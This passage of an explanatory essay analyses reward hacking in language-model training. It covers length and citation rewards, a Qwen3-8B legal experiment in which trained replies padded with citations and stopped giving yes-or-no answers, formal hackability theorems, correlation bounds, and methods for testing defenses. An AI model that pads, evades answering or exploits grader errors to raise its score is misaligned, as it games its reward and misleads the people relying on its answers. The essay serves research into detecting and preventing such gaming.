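Combining inputs blocks more gaming than using one alone. With evidence, the question and a second answer, a program could reject the 412 rehearsals and the Moon's orbit in a biography of Michael Collins. It might still credit his zodiac sign, because that detail is true, about him and not yet mentioned. How the inputs enter the score also matters, as the weak relevance term in Meta's training run showed.

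A measure can also be developed with information that is unavailable when it is used. Amatya and colleagues describe FAITH as training a separate language model to predict whether a response contains the correct answer, then using its predictions as the reward. This model learns from correct answers but has to judge new responses without them, so text that misleads it can still earn a reward.

### Why the text alone can't be enough

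A program that counts names and figures never receives the question, so the phrase about Maria Lopez and the Rotary Club raises the score of a medical answer as much as that of a report on lithium supplies. A model can therefore learn one such phrase and add it to every answer.

This argument assumes that adding text never lowers the score. Simple counts meet that condition, but a score with a length penalty does not. Let E be the number of names and figures, N the number of words and c the penalty per word:

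Score = E − c · N

The Lopez phrase has four names and dates in 11 words, so it raises the score only if c is below 0.36. But a model can write denser padding, such as a bare list of one-word names, which has one name per word and raises the score whenever c is below 1. If c is 1 or more, no text can score above zero, so an empty response scores at least as high as any other. Any penalty of this kind that lets useful detail raise the score therefore lets the list raise it too.

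If answers have a maximum length and a score depends only on their text, with or without a penalty, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving the same reply to every question. There are only finitely many possible answers, so at least one has the highest score, and its score is the same whatever the question. Training may never reach this extreme, but such a score doesn't reward the model for responding to the question.

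#### A model trained to sound like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a score of this kind. They gave it yes-or-no legal questions and told it to end each reply with its answer. The reward was a weighted sum of the reply's length and the number of legal citations and legal terms it contained.

After training, the replies contained about eleven times as many citations and legal terms, and their average length rose from 107 to 193 words. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent because the share of replies with a final yes or no dropped from 90.0 to 10.9 percent.

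The program cut replies off at 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. In the second half of training the replies averaged 250 tokens, so many probably ended before the model reached its answer. Sahoo and Shenk could not separate this effect from a learned reluctance to commit. The hard limit on length therefore didn't stop the padding, and may have caused it to displace the answer.

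They also prove that a model that never gives a final yes or no scores at least as high as one that does, if both write text of the same length with the same number of citations and legal terms. This follows almost directly from the formula, which gives no points for a final answer.

One of their remedies is an extra reward for correct answers. With any positive weight, a long reply that ends in the correct answer would outscore the same reply without it. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 for style, while replies late in training averaged about 1.0, so the weight would have to exceed roughly 2 for the short correct answer to outscore a long evasion. Even then, a long reply with the correct answer would outscore the short one by about 2 points, so the remedy would still reward padding.

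### Surprise is not relevance

Core's weights favor surprising claims, but a surprising claim may tell the reader nothing about the question. The difference can be measured. Let P(a) be the probability that the reader gives to each possible answer a. The reader's uncertainty, in bits, is

H(A) = −sum of P(a) · log₂ P(a)

The information that a detail d gives about the question is the drop in this uncertainty:

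Information from d = H(A) − H(A | d)

where H(A | d) is the uncertainty that remains after the reader has seen d.

Suppose someone asks whether a museum is open on Mondays and thinks yes and no are equally likely, so they have 1 bit of uncertainty. A reliable "yes" removes it. If they are instead told that ticket 617 won the museum's raffle, in which 1,024 tickets had an equal chance, that message has a surprisal of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. But the raffle has nothing to do with the opening hours, so they are as uncertain as before.

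| Reply | Surprisal (bits) | Information about the question (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes. | 1 | 1 |
| Ticket 617 won the raffle. | 10 | 0 |
| Yes, and ticket 617 won the raffle. | 11 | 1 |
| Yes, it is open on Mondays. Monday is an opening day. | 1 | 1 |

A statement that the reader already knows for certain has no surprisal and gives no information about any question, so a surprisal filter can safely remove it. But the filter can't remove the raffle ticket without also removing the plain "yes", which has much lower surprisal.

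Question-relative information has problems of its own. A false "yes" removes a trusting reader's uncertainty just as well as a true one, so the formula gives it 1 bit too. A program that knows the correct answer, a*, could use a different formula:

Score of d = log₂ P(a* | d) − log₂ P(a*)

A reliable "yes" still scores 1 bit if it is correct. A false one that lowers the reader's probability of the correct answer from 50 to 5 percent scores −3.3 bits. The raffle ticket scores zero. This version needs evidence as well as the question.

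Both formulas also need a list of possible answers. For a biography, a developer must decide which differences between two accounts of a life count as different answers, much as someone must decide what matters when setting importance weights. If every difference counts, Collins's zodiac sign gives log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, to a reader who considers all twelve signs equally likely. If only differences in his career count, it gives no bits.

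### A theorem about imperfect rewards

Even with better inputs, a score is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is what the developer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a proxy is completely safe to optimize. The paper compares policies. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to every possible next word after every possible text. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has a higher average proxy score and the other has a higher average true reward.

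Their main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an open region, in which every small change to the probabilities gives another policy in the set. A proxy can then be unhackable only in two cases:

- The proxy or the true reward is constant, so it doesn't distinguish between policies.
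- The proxy ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward.

The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, meets the condition. The paper's abstract mentions only constant rewards, but the theorem covers both cases. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the highest proxy reward doesn't avoid the result, because the smaller set also includes an open region.

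An invented example with three replies to one question shows how strict the definition is.

| Reply | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 10 | 10 |
| Padded answer | 9 | 2 |
| Evasion | 0 | 0 |

The score ranks the replies correctly, but it can misrank models. A model that always pads has a true value of 9 and a score of 2, while one that tosses a coin between the clear answer and the evasion averages 5 on both. The second model scores higher although the first is more useful, so the score is hackable.

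#### What the theorem implies for text scores

A specificity measure that is not constant can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the reader's interests would. None of the measures in the comparison table comes close. But the theorem doesn't predict what training will do. In the example, a model that maximized the score would always write the clear answer, which also has the highest true value. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, and they say their definition is arguably too strict.

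The theorem may not strictly apply to language models either. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent don't fill an open region of the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets of policies without such a region allow unhackable proxies.

For a finite set of policies, they prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line, as three would if one were a mixture of the other two. The proof starts from the true reward, so it doesn't help a developer who has only a proxy.

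Skalse and colleagues also give a rule of thumb, using the example of a robot that cleans a house. The proxy can safely leave out some rooms if together they matter less than any single room it includes. By the same rule, a checklist for answers can safely ignore padding only if all the padding a model could add does less harm than one missing fact. Without a length limit, that condition fails because enough padding can make the answer hard to find.

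### Guarantees for small changes

Later work asks for less than safety over all policies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the score correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, such as the model before training. By their definition, reward hacking occurs if optimizing the score leaves the true reward below the base policy's. They prove that

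Gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations of the base policy's outputs. χ² measures how far the new policy's outputs have moved from the base policy's. It is the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus 1.

The specificity ratio can illustrate the bound, since its correlation with accounting students' ratings was 0.51. Suppose the correlation were the same for a model's answers, the answers' scores followed a bell curve, and a program always picked the highest-scoring of n answers. For this procedure, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

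| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | √χ² | Lower bound on the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.51 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | −31 |

With six answers to choose from, the chosen answers may well keep getting better, but the theorem's bound no longer rules out that they get worse.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model using a small reward model as the score and a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. Unrestricted training lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the true reward rose, but only slightly, to 16.94 using χ² divergence and 16.81 using the more common KL divergence.

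A penalty for diverging from the starting model may be less effective against padding. Ordinary models already write irrelevant and repeated claims, so a model can add more of them without diverging much.

Two other approaches also relax the requirement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition by Skalse and colleagues only to a reference policy and the policy that results from optimizing the repaired reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, so that the result depends less on the flaws of any single reward.

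### Making padding cost more than answering

A measure can be hackable and still be useful, as long as padding scores lower than answering well among the outputs that a model can reach in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that reducing a rich goal to a single score doesn't prove that hacking must occur, because the score may still order the outputs correctly for a particular task.

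Research on training supports this reply. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a scorer makes an error than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop or ruin its progress. Most of the studies used mathematical tasks, so the conclusion may not fully apply to long answers.

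*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the damage from a wrongly rewarded behavior depends mainly on how common the behavior is at the start of training and how well it aligns with the true reward. In one experiment, a checker accepted wrong numbers within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting them on only one side lowered the checker's initial error rate but worsened the training results. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe.

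The same applies to a measure that penalizes unnecessary sentences, as FORK does. Suppose an answer has n sentences and the grader accepts a share P of them as necessary and correct. The model adds a useless sentence that the grader wrongly accepts with probability f. The expected change in precision is

(f − P) / (n + 1)

Padding lowers precision on average as long as f, the share of useless sentences the grader wrongly accepts, is below P, the precision before padding. If an answer has ten sentences, P is 60 percent and f is 20 percent, adding one useless sentence lowers precision by 3.6 points on average. But f is an average across all kinds of padding. If the grader accepts 90 percent of one kind, such as cautious remarks about dosage, adding one of those raises precision by 2.7 points on average. A model in training would tend to write more of that kind, so the defense depends on how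 well the grader judges the most convincing padding the model can produce.

The reply from cost also assumes that the model can answer well. When a model knows little about the subject, as with Leon Wildes in Meta's training run, it can realistically only pad, guess or admit ignorance. The measure then has to score padding below an honest "I don't know", but many of the measures already give that answer a zero.

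### How to test a defense

The most direct test of a defense is to train a model on the defended measure and have people judge its output without using that measure. Nobody appears to have done this with Core. Xu and colleagues suggest that measures like theirs could serve as training rewards but leave this to future work. The training with FORK comes closer, but its published win rates were judged by another language model rather than by people.

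A good test would train copies of one model on the measure with and without its defense, several times each. The questions should include some that the model can't answer well. The runs should be long, since a model may take hundreds of steps to begin exploiting a flaw. At regular intervals, people would mark each claim in the answers as useful, trivial, repeated, irrelevant or invented, without knowing which model wrote it.

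Judging must not rely on the same features as the reward. Sahoo and Shenk built a warning score from citations, legal terms and length, the same three features they rewarded. Training raised the score from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1, and it could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues are a partial example of this test, since their panel of three language models judged answers both with and without the training rubrics. The models matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. But the panel is expensive to run, because evaluating one checkpoint on 300 test questions with about 26 criteria each takes roughly 23,000 verdicts.

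The test would still be necessary with a larger model. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with the weak grader on two larger models, one twice the size of the original and the other more than four times its size. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose about as much as before.

The defense would pass if useful claims increased along with the score and padding grew only in the models trained without the defense. If padding didn't grow in those models either, the training was too short or too weak to test the defense.
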